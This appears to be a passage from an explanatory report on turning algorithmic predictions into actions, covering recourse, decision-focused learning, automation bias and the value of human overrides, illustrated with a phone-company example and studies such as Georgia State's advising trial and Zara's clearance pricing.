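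A better search would not make up for bad estimates of what the plans achieve. Suppose each plan's estimated value is within ε of its true value, and the search finds a plan whose estimated value is within δ of the highest estimate. The chosen plan can then be worse than the best plan by as much as 2ε + δ, because the estimates could overrate the chosen plan by ε and underrate the best one by ε. A faster computer can reduce δ, but reducing ε requires better evidence.

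Nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves real decisions. Van de Poll suggests testing this by giving people the same facts either as ordinary descriptions or as states and transitions, and counting the infeasible plans they propose. Independent tests would be especially useful because van de Poll intends the framework for a software tool called the Virtual Data Scientist.

### Advice for the person affected

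A bank that refuses someone a loan could tell them what would change its decision. This is *actionable recourse*, and its recipient is the applicant rather than the bank's staff. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on, such as income but not age. Their method searches for the cheapest feasible action a that changes the model's output from a refusal to an approval:

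minimise cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's present data, f is the model and A(x) is the set of changes open to that applicant. In a hypothetical example, someone could get credit by going from five credit cards to three, by cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account. If no feasible action would get the applicant credit, the method can prove that.

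A list like this can overstate how much an applicant must change, because changing one thing often changes another. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. If salary and savings were independent, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings. The score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so the applicant needs a raise of only $10,000 rather than $25,000.

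A system may advise a rejected loan applicant to get a raise that the applicant cannot get. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) let each person rule out changes that are impossible for them and rate the difficulty of the rest. Ruling changes out made it substantially harder to find realistic recommendations that would reverse the decision. A system that ignores these limits can therefore appear to offer everyone a way to get a loan when some people have none. Budde and colleagues also found that such a system can hide differences between social groups in how difficult the recommended changes are.

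Much like actionable advice for managers, recourse must be feasible and requires causal knowledge. But it aims to change the model's decision rather than improve the outcome. If someone deleted Ms Hale's two complaints from the phone company's records, her score might drop from 0.71 to below the cut-off of 0.62, but she would still have no signal at home and would probably still leave.

### Computing the best action

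*Prescriptive analytics* computes the best action for a stated objective, such as the lowest cost or the shortest journey. According to *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), the dominant method in many applications is still to predict the unknown quantities and then find the action that would be best if the predictions were right. However, a more accurate prediction doesn't always lead to a better decision.

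Suppose one of the phone company's engineers has to drive to a faulty mast and can take either of two roads. The company has two forecasts of the journey times:

| | North road | South road | Total error | Road chosen | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual time | 30 min | 35 min | – | North | – |
| Forecast A | 34 min | 33 min | 6 min | South | 5 min |
| Forecast B | 20 min | 45 min | 20 min | North | None |

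Forecast A is much more accurate, but its small errors put the roads in the wrong order. Forecast B is wrong by ten minutes on each road and still sends the engineer the right way. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, propose training models to reduce the last column instead of the total error. They define the loss as the true cost of the decision based on the forecast, minus the cost of the best possible decision. In their experiments on routes and investment portfolios, this helped most when the model was too simple for the real pattern. *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024) gives the intuition that errors in predicting traffic don't matter, however large, on a road that nobody would take.

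More accurate predictions can also lead to worse decisions when an organisation rations help. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) studies a maternal health programme that sends voice messages and can make only a limited number of service calls to keep people listening. The method with the smallest prediction error consistently produced worse decisions than a method that learned from the quality of the decisions. The second method's advantage was larger when there was less data to learn from.

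Organisations can also measure the quality of decisions directly. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2014) proposes a "coefficient of prescriptiveness", which compares the cost of a system's decisions with the costs of deciding without the data and of deciding with perfect foresight. A coefficient of 1 means the decisions are as good as those made with perfect foresight.

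Prescriptive analytics can produce actionable recommendations, but it only accounts for what someone has put into the model. If the phone company asks for the fewest departures this quarter, the model may recommend discounts that cost more than the customers are worth. If nobody has entered the £200 limit, it may recommend handsets that the manager cannot approve. Even when the objective and limits are right, a manager who receives only the top option cannot compare it with the alternatives.

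### Easy to act on, easy to approve unread

A software vendor might call a recommendation actionable because it is easy to carry out. Suppose the phone company's system has a button marked "Approve all 1,000 offers". The offers are specific, the manager has the authority to make them, and they fit the budget exactly. One click sends them all, including a discount for Ms Hale that won't fix her signal.

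The button helps the manager carry out the action but not decide whether to take it. If the screen shows no evidence or alternatives, the recommendations fail two of the five conditions. A harder case is a system that shows good evidence and a fair comparison for each customer when the manager clicks on the name. These recommendations are actionable, because the manager could use them to make a real choice. But reading a thousand of them at a minute each would take almost 17 hours, while approving them all takes a second, so the manager may well approve them unread.

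So actionable recommendations are not enough to keep a person in charge. That is no reason for the company to make them difficult to carry out, because pointless forms waste time that the manager could spend on hard cases. If the company's tests show that the offers work well, it could reasonably let the software send them. But it should then acknowledge that it has delegated the decision and check the results, instead of treating each click as evidence of human judgement.

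A recommendation can be actionable even when it is tedious to carry out. Asking the network department to repair an aerial might require a form, two emails and a week of waiting, but still be the best way to keep a customer.

### What linked alerts to action at Georgia State

At Georgia State University, a programme that combined alerts with intensive advising raised graduation rates. The programme, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), was for students who came from low-income families or whose parents had not been to college. Advisors helped these students plan their degrees and contacted them early when alerts suggested they were getting into difficulty. *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, an independent evaluation by Ithaka S+R, compared students randomly assigned in 2016 to the programme or to normal advising. After six years, 68% of the 488 students in the programme had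 graduated, compared with 61% of the 476 others (p = 0.018). Most of the gain was among Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% in the programme and 55% outside it.

The programme also ran at ten other universities, and none of them saw a significant rise in graduation. Across all eleven, with 10,037 students, 70% graduated in each group. One good result out of eleven could be luck, since even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be roughly an 18% chance that at least one university would show a difference this strong in either direction. But Georgia State differed from the other ten because it led the project and ran the programme for six years rather than three.

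The trial tested the whole package, so the 7 points are not the effect of the alerts alone. At Georgia State, students outside the programme also had advisors who used data and contacted them early, though less intensively. The trial therefore compared more intensive support with less, and the main differences were in what advisors could do once they knew a student was struggling.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied how Georgia State's advisors made these decisions. Over four years, five specially trained advisors held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 listed interventions they used, such as correcting a student's timetable, sending them to see an instructor or arranging career counselling. These interventions are specific actions, unlike the Wisconsin system's risk labels.

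The advisors chose what to recommend by talking to each student. One student was struggling with maths and wanted to take it in the summer. The advisor knew the student had already managed two summer courses, and agreed that they should withdraw. Another wanted a break from maths but needed more credits to stay on track, so the advisor pressed them to take it in the autumn. An alert that both students were having trouble with maths would not have shown that they needed different advice.

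To find out how common this was, Schechtman and colleagues paired students who looked nearly identical in the university's records, then tested whether an advisor's action predicted how a student would do beyond what the records could predict. It did for five of the 20 types of intervention. These five made up 67% of all recorded interventions and may have relied on things that advisors knew and an algorithm did not. The test cannot prove this, because students who ask for help with next term's timetable, for example, were probably going to come back anyway. The researchers also had no record of the risk scores, so they could not trace any intervention back to an alert. The advisors' notes support the researchers' interpretation, with reasons such as a health condition that made it hard to walk between classes.

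Advisors at the other universities often lacked the authority, time or information to do the same. At eight of these universities, students kept another main advisor in their department. Some of these departmental advisors questioned why the new ones were there, and students often preferred the advisor they already had. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and at others advisors had to search through the data themselves to find students who needed help. Six sites lost staff, which pushed caseloads well above the planned 150 students per advisor. Georgia State's advisors did not meet their students more often than advisors elsewhere, so the number of meetings doesn't explain the difference. Ithaka S+R points instead to the quality of Georgia State's alerts and student support, and to a centralised advising system that already worked in much the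 same way.

This kind of support is expensive. Georgia State had reduced its normal caseload from 700 students per advisor to 300, and the programme cut it further to about 150. Schechtman and colleagues warn that colleges that use algorithms to save money on advisors are unlikely to get the same results.

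## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice and missing what the system misses

Unlike Georgia State's advisors, the retention manager has no time to talk to everyone on the list, and may simply go along with it. An *error of commission* means following wrong advice, as when the manager offers Ms Hale a discount because the list says to, although the note about her poor signal is on the screen. An *error of omission* means overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose another customer, Mr Pryce, has written twice to say he is leaving, but the model gives him a low score and leaves him off the list. The manager makes this error if he or she never opens Mr Pryce's file as a result.

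Automation bias can lead managers to accept wrong advice or miss what the system misses, because they rely on the system instead of checking. The idea comes from aviation research. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) draws on early work, including Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), that described people using automated output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it.

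### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Suppose the phone company takes 100 recommendations, works out afterwards which were right, and compares how two managers handled them. The system was right in 90 cases and wrong in 10. One manager reads the files. The other strikes eight names off the list at random, so as to look careful. The counts are invented:

| | Manager who reads the files | Manager who strikes off eight names |
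|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 89 | 83 |
| Right advice, rejected (under-reliance) | 1 | 7 |
| Wrong advice, accepted (over-reliance) | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 7 | 1 |
| Total accepted | 92 | 92 |
| Total handled correctly | 96 | 84 |

Both managers accepted 92% of the advice, so their acceptance rates don't show which of them was checking it. The difference is visible only in the ten cases where the system was wrong, in which the first manager accepted the advice three times (30%) and the second nine times (90%). The second manager would have done better by accepting all the advice, which was correct 90 times.

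Researchers sometimes use the acceptance rate anyway. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias as the rate at which participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. By that measure, the two managers are equally biased. A better measure is how often people agree with wrong recommendations. This was the most common measure in the 35 studies that *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed. Those studies appeared between 2015 and 2025 and had 19,774 participants in total. About a third of the studies were on healthcare.

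But accepting wrong advice doesn't prove bias either. The manager might have made the same mistake without the system, or the file might have contained no sign that the advice was wrong. It can also be sensible not to check. Suppose reading a file takes five minutes, costs £2.50 of the manager's time, and catches seven of the ten errors in every hundred cases. For a hundred £50 discounts, checking costs £250 and prevents £350 of wasted offers. For a hundred £5 phone calls, it costs the same but prevents only £35 of waste. A manager who approves the calls without reading the files is showing *justified reliance*, unless a call made in error does more harm than its £5 price, as the calls did in Ascarza's South American experiment.

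The table also cannot include Mr Pryce, because the system made no recommendation about him. To count errors of omission, the company would have to examine some of the customers the system passed over.

### Complacency and anchoring

*Complacency* usually means monitoring a system too little because one expects it to work. A manager who stops looking at the weekly figures is complacent, even in a month when nothing goes wrong. According to Romeo and Conti, researchers disagree about whether complacency is separate from automation bias. Some point to different causes, while Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat the two as overlapping results of how people pay attention and make decisions. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is still useful when choosing a remedy, because a manager can study a recommendation closely and still defer to it against the evidence.

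*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, whether it comes from a machine, a colleague or a price tag. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common measure of how far advice moves a person, the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If the manager thinks Ms Hale has a 50% chance of leaving, sees a score of 70% and settles on 60%, then w = 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

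A weight above 0 can be reasonable. If two estimates are independent and about equally good, it makes sense to move halfway towards the other one. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. The weight is evidence of bias when people give it to advice they could have known was poor.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

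Researchers can separate automation bias from ordinary anchoring by giving people identical wrong advice and changing only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh; the others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked them to give their own mark.

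They measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one:

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's suggestion | Average gap, AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 0.30 points larger after adjustment for differences between the teachers (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). That is 22% of the 1.38-point gap under the colleague label. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The estimate for lenient marks is imprecise, but in an analysis of all the teachers together, the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

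The 22% increase is less than a third of a point on a ten-point scale. The suggested mark was three points out, and teachers corrected only about half of a harsh error even when they thought a colleague had made it. Anchoring probably explains some of the remaining gap, though the experiment had no group of teachers who marked the exercise without a suggestion. The experiment does show that some teachers deferred to the AI on a task where they could work out the right mark by counting correct answers.

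It is less clear why the label has this effect. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers afterwards how they saw whoever had given the mark, and estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. They take this to mean that teachers thought the AI was more competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

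### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Another approach is to record what people decide on their own, then show them advice and count how often a right answer turns into a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

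The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample is above or below a threshold, because a DNA test can miss mutations if there are too few tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% and counted an answer as right if it was on the correct side. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right answer wrong 38 times.

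Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 spoiled answers, 7% of the 560 estimates, as the rate of automation bias. This could be too high, because the experts never repeated the task without the AI, and someone who judges a borderline image twice may give answers on different sides of 25% anyway. It could instead be too low, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Calculated in the same way, the rate for the manager who reads the files would be 3% rather than 30%.

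The experts gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. These nearly equal weights would be reasonable if the AI was about as good as the experts. However, poor estimates from the AI still influenced the experts, though less strongly, which suggests that they could not fully disregard bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated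 rates were 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, although this figure appears to include people who had no reason to change their first answer because it already agreed with the advice.

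### Doctors who could see the results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people who follow bad advice eventually notice the results, in two experiments with 105 and 118 practising doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

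The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Share treated, "highly sensitive" | Share treated, "less sensitive" | Rating, "highly sensitive" | Rating, "less sensitive" | Correct rating |
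|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels changed both what the doctors did and what they later believed about the drug. Following the advice also made its errors harder to detect. A doctor who gave the useless drug to 78% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients left only six or seven of them untreated, too few to judge well how many would have recovered anyway. The phone company has the same problem if it makes an offer to every customer with a high score.

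The AI did not cause all of the doctors' errors. They gave the useless drug a rating of 47 even for patients whom the AI had labelled less sensitive, and whom they had mostly left untreated. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality, crediting a treatment for recoveries that would have happened anyway. The labels added a further 20 points to the rating for the other group.

It is also debatable whether the doctors were wrong to defer. The disease was new to them, nobody had told them that the AI was experimental, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been a reasonable response to this uncertainty. The uncertainty justifies deferring on the early patients better than it justifies the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also had no group that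 received labels from a human expert, so they cannot show whether the doctors deferred more because the labels came from an AI.

### Why people accept wrong advice

People may avoid checking because it takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker marked ten figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, as correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures and planted the errors. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

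Workers who had to type in a correction rejected fewer figures than workers who only had to click. They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. They handled 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other group, and the two groups were equally accurate after adjustment for other factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accurately cites this as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct an AI, but it omits the drop in mistaken rejections. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree without making their decisions worse overall. It would do more harm in a job where missing an error is much worse than making a needless correction.

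Some errors are also harder to recognise. The workers caught 82% of misspelt figures and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. Many workers may not have understood the rules well enough to see the problem. Because nobody did the task without suggestions, Beck and colleagues could not measure how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

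Workload can have a similar effect because it leaves less attention for checking. Earlier reviews, which Romeo and Conti summarise, identify overload as one of the most important causes of automation bias, especially when the output is difficult to verify. The pathology study partly supports this. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, the average weight they gave the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. But the AI led them to change a right answer to a wrong one 19 times both with the time limit and without it. Those wrong answers were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points out, compared with 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. In other research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, time pressure sometimes made people rely on automation less.

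The evidence conflicts on whether people's attitudes to AI affect how often they accept its mistakes. In the emissions experiment, workers with a more favourable view of AI let more errors through, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a correlation, since nobody can assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the workers had completed the attitude survey. In the first experiment on doctors, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability affected how closely they followed its labels. Beliefs about AI did not predict mistakes in the aircraft experiment either. One of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found that radiologists rated advice lower in quality if it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. An organisation therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will catch the errors.

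A good record can also make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This is partly reasonable, since a system that is nearly always right needs less checking. Total mistakes can therefore fall while automation bias gets worse. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and the manager catches half of the errors, leaving 10. If a new version is wrong in 2 cases and the manager stops checking, only 2 errors remain. The company is better off, but the manager is no longer a safeguard and may not notice if the new version starts to fail.

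It is unclear how quickly a record has this effect. A study in Romeo and Conti's review found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first. Beck and colleagues tested the same idea by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this did not affect how people handled the other seven. A few early errors may not be enough to change what people expect of an AI. Offering a bonus to the top 10% did not make the workers more accurate either, perhaps because the bonus was only £0.75 or because they were already trying their best.

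### Missing what the system misses

Most of these experiments measure only errors of commission, because it is easy to show people a wrong recommendation and see whether they accept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not detect errors of omission, since participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers.

Errors of omission are harder to catch at work as well. The manager can find wrong offers by checking the thousand names on the list, but finding customers like Mr Pryce would mean searching the 99,000 names that are not on it. At a minute each, that would take 1,650 hours, about a year's work for one person. Even an attentive manager will miss Mr Pryce if they check only the names on the list.

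The studies that did examine omission suggest it is a serious problem. In one that Romeo and Conti review, people found it harder to notice when an AI had missed a target than when it had raised a false alarm. Another tested 27 radiologists on mammograms. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept an AI rating that was too high, but errors of omission were about equally common at every level of experience. If that holds elsewhere, assigning senior staff to review alerts will do more to catch false alarms than to find what the system has missed.

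A system can be designed to withhold advice when its predictions are uncertain, so that people judge those cases themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, which are problems that the clinicians missed. One possible reason is that people take the lack of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong.

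### Experts doing their own work

In many experiments on automation bias, people do unfamiliar tasks, where relying on advice makes sense. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies of systems that help people analyse data, many of which explain their recommendations. They report that many studies have found automation bias while others have found little or none, and that findings conflict on whether experts show it. They also criticise researchers for testing too few of the people who would use these systems, so a result from online volunteers may not hold for professionals. Experts might be harder to mislead on familiar work because, as Ziadeh and Knoche note, they can make decisions from the raw data alone.

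The experiments on experts partly support this. The labels strongly affected the doctors, whose expertise was of little use with an invented disease and an invented drug. The AI label had a small effect on the teachers, who were marking, which is part of their job. In the pathology study, which used a routine task and a real AI system, the more experienced experts relied on the AI less. But these studies measured different things, so their results cannot show how much the effect shrinks when people do familiar work.

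Comparisons within a single study are more useful, and some show large effects on familiar work. Among the 27 radiologists reading mammograms, the least experienced were 80% accurate when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These figures overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the comparison also includes the benefit of right advice. In another study that Romeo and Conti describe, 30 doctors interpreted heart traces. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among those training in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among the others. Expertise helped in both studies, but even the best-qualified groups misjudged more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong.

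Other studies found no general tendency to defer. Romeo and Conti describe research on employment decisions in which people followed an algorithm's advice mainly when it matched their stereotypes. Participants were more inclined to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. Two further studies in the review also found no automation bias and point instead to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A manager with this bias could reject many recommendations and still fail to correct the system's errors, because errors that fitted the manager's beliefs would look right.

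Experts can also give AI too little weight, as professional radiologists did in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information. This is a mistake if both are based on the same scan, because agreement between them is then weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. Radiologists seem to defer too much in some experiments and too little in others, so an organisation cannot tell from profession alone which error to expect.

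## Why managers override AI advice and what their overrides are worth

When the retention manager cancelled Ms Hale's discount and arranged a call about the new mast instead, the phone company could have asked why the manager departed from the advice and whether doing so helped. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, since a manager can make a good override out of dislike for computers or a bad one after careful thought.

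*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to follow advice because it comes from an algorithm. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites research in which people were more averse to algorithms when outcomes were uncertain or the task was subjective, and less averse when they could make small changes to the output. It also cites research in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, even when the advice was wrong. *Status quo bias* is a preference for the way things already work, so a manager with this bias would resist any new method, including one that a human consultant proposed.

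*Private information* is information the person has and the system lacks, such as the date when Ms Hale's mast starts working. It is probably the best reason for an override, but only if it is relevant to the outcome. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges, gives the example of whether the local football team won that week. A judge may have the result when the algorithm doesn't, but it is irrelevant to whether the defendant will turn up in court.

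### Zara's clearance sales

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides every week which prices to cut and by how much. These managers used to work from a weekly report on remaining stock, recent sales and when each group of products would sell out. They usually cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge groups. Under company rules, two groups that reach the same price must stay together for the rest of the sale, which leaves the manager with fewer prices to set.

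In 2008 Zara tested a tool that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that would bring in the most revenue. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the tool gradually elsewhere and left the final decision to managers. Because their bonuses depended on revenue, the company expected them to follow the advice. But in the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed only 61.0% of the recommendations, and managers in franchise countries followed 46.4%. Managers often cut prices that the tool recommended leaving unchanged.

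The advice could easily look wrong to someone used to clearing stock. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left. At €40 it would sell 80 and take €3,200, and at €30 it would sell all 100 and take €3,000. A tool that maximises revenue will recommend €40, even though 20 coats will be left over.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the winter 2010 data to work out when managers were most likely to override:

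| | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| Change in chance of an override for each extra week the stock would last | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| Change for each extra group of products to price | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |

Both kinds of manager overrode the advice more when a lot of stock was left, which is when the old rule called for a price cut. Habit explains this pattern better than a general distrust of algorithms does. Zara had modelled the screen on the old reports and kept the stock figures prominent, which may have reinforced the habit.

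When they had extra work, managers of Zara's own stores went back to merging prices, while franchise managers left more of the decisions to the tool. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers of Zara's own stores, who all worked at headquarters in Spain, may have felt they had to prove themselves to their colleagues. The researchers interpret the overrides as evidence of status quo bias, but accept that company records can't prove a psychological cause.

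Zara then tried to draw managers' attention to revenue. In summer 2011 the screen began showing revenue from the sale so far divided by the full-price value of the initial stock. This had no significant effect on how often managers followed the advice. A score of 38 out of 100, for example, means little without something to compare it with. In summer 2012 Zara added each manager's own score for the same week of the previous year. Relative to managers of Zara's own stores, franchise managers' adherence to the advice rose by about 9.5 percentage points from the 46.4% baseline.

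This was not a randomised experiment. Zara changed everyone's screen at once, and the managers in the comparison group had helped to design the changes. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the advice least, and fell by 4.7 among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this difference could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high figures to move back towards the average. After both changes, managers still followed less than 70% of the recommendations on average.

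The Zara study mainly explains why managers override the tool. The pilot gives good reason to think that following the tool makes more money on average, but nobody tested which later overrides made money and which lost it.

### Caseworkers who left the advice unopened

Managers of Zara's own stores had to use the tool, though they could reject its advice. In the Swiss trial mentioned earlier, caseworkers could choose whether to use a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and they mostly did not open it (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*).

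In 2005 the researchers randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers in 21 employment offices access to the tool. It predicted how many months each jobseeker would spend in stable work over the next year under each option, which was to start one of six to eight kinds of programme now or to start none. It also marked the options that were clearly better than the rest. The researchers calculated the same predictions for the other caseworkers' clients but kept the results hidden.

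Caseworkers with access looked at the predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers. Of all the jobseekers in this group, 12% got the option the tool ranked highest and 29% got one of the options it marked as best. The percentages were the same in the group whose caseworkers couldn't see the predictions, so access to the tool seems to have made no difference to which options jobseekers got. The trial therefore can't show whether the advice was any good.

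J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* reports that the researchers think the caseworkers either trusted their own judgement more or feared the tool would later restrict their freedom. Many caseworkers also had different aims. In a survey that Behncke and colleagues cite, about 40% said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation. Another 35% chose lasting employment, and only 25% chose a quick return to work, which Swiss law emphasises. A caseworker who mainly wants to improve a client's personal situation has little reason to follow a tool that counts months in work.

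The caseworkers' confidence in their own judgement was probably misplaced. In earlier Swiss studies, their choices of programme seemed to work no better than random allocation. They have few chances to learn, because they often lose track of clients who leave the employment office.

If an employment service leaves caseworkers completely free, they may ignore the tool, but Behncke and colleagues warn that forcing them to comply will damage their motivation and waste what they know about each client. Even the fear of compulsion can stop a project. Canada built a similar system in the 1990s but never used it, partly because front-line staff saw it as a threat to their jobs.

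### Blocking overrides at random

A company can find out what overrides are worth by carrying out some of them and blocking others at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, did this with a retailer of replacement car parts. An algorithm flagged underperforming parts for removal from the shelves, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

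The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they increased it by more than 23% for growth-stage parts, which had only recently come onto the market. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline.

The buyers probably did better with new parts because they had private information about them. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, so an independent retailer has almost no sales history to forecast demand from. But the manufacturers that supply the dealers already know which parts are selling, and buyers told the researchers that they talk to these manufacturers all the time.

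People may also do better when they correct the information going into an algorithm instead of its final decision. In a field experiment at a spare-parts chain, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast that the algorithm used to work out inventory. The merchants' changes increased profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. A merchant who hears that a part is about to sell well can raise the forecast and leave the algorithm to do the calculations for each store.

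The 4.92% gain from changing inputs and the 5.77% loss from overriding outputs come from separate experiments, neither of which compared the two methods directly, so they don't show that changing inputs is better. New products alone can't explain much of the difference, since only 521 of the 17,476 products in the later experiment (3%) were in their growth stage, according to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. That experiment also measured forecast accuracy separately from profit, and Kesavan and colleagues report that better forecasts did not necessarily produce more profit.

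### Zalando's discounts

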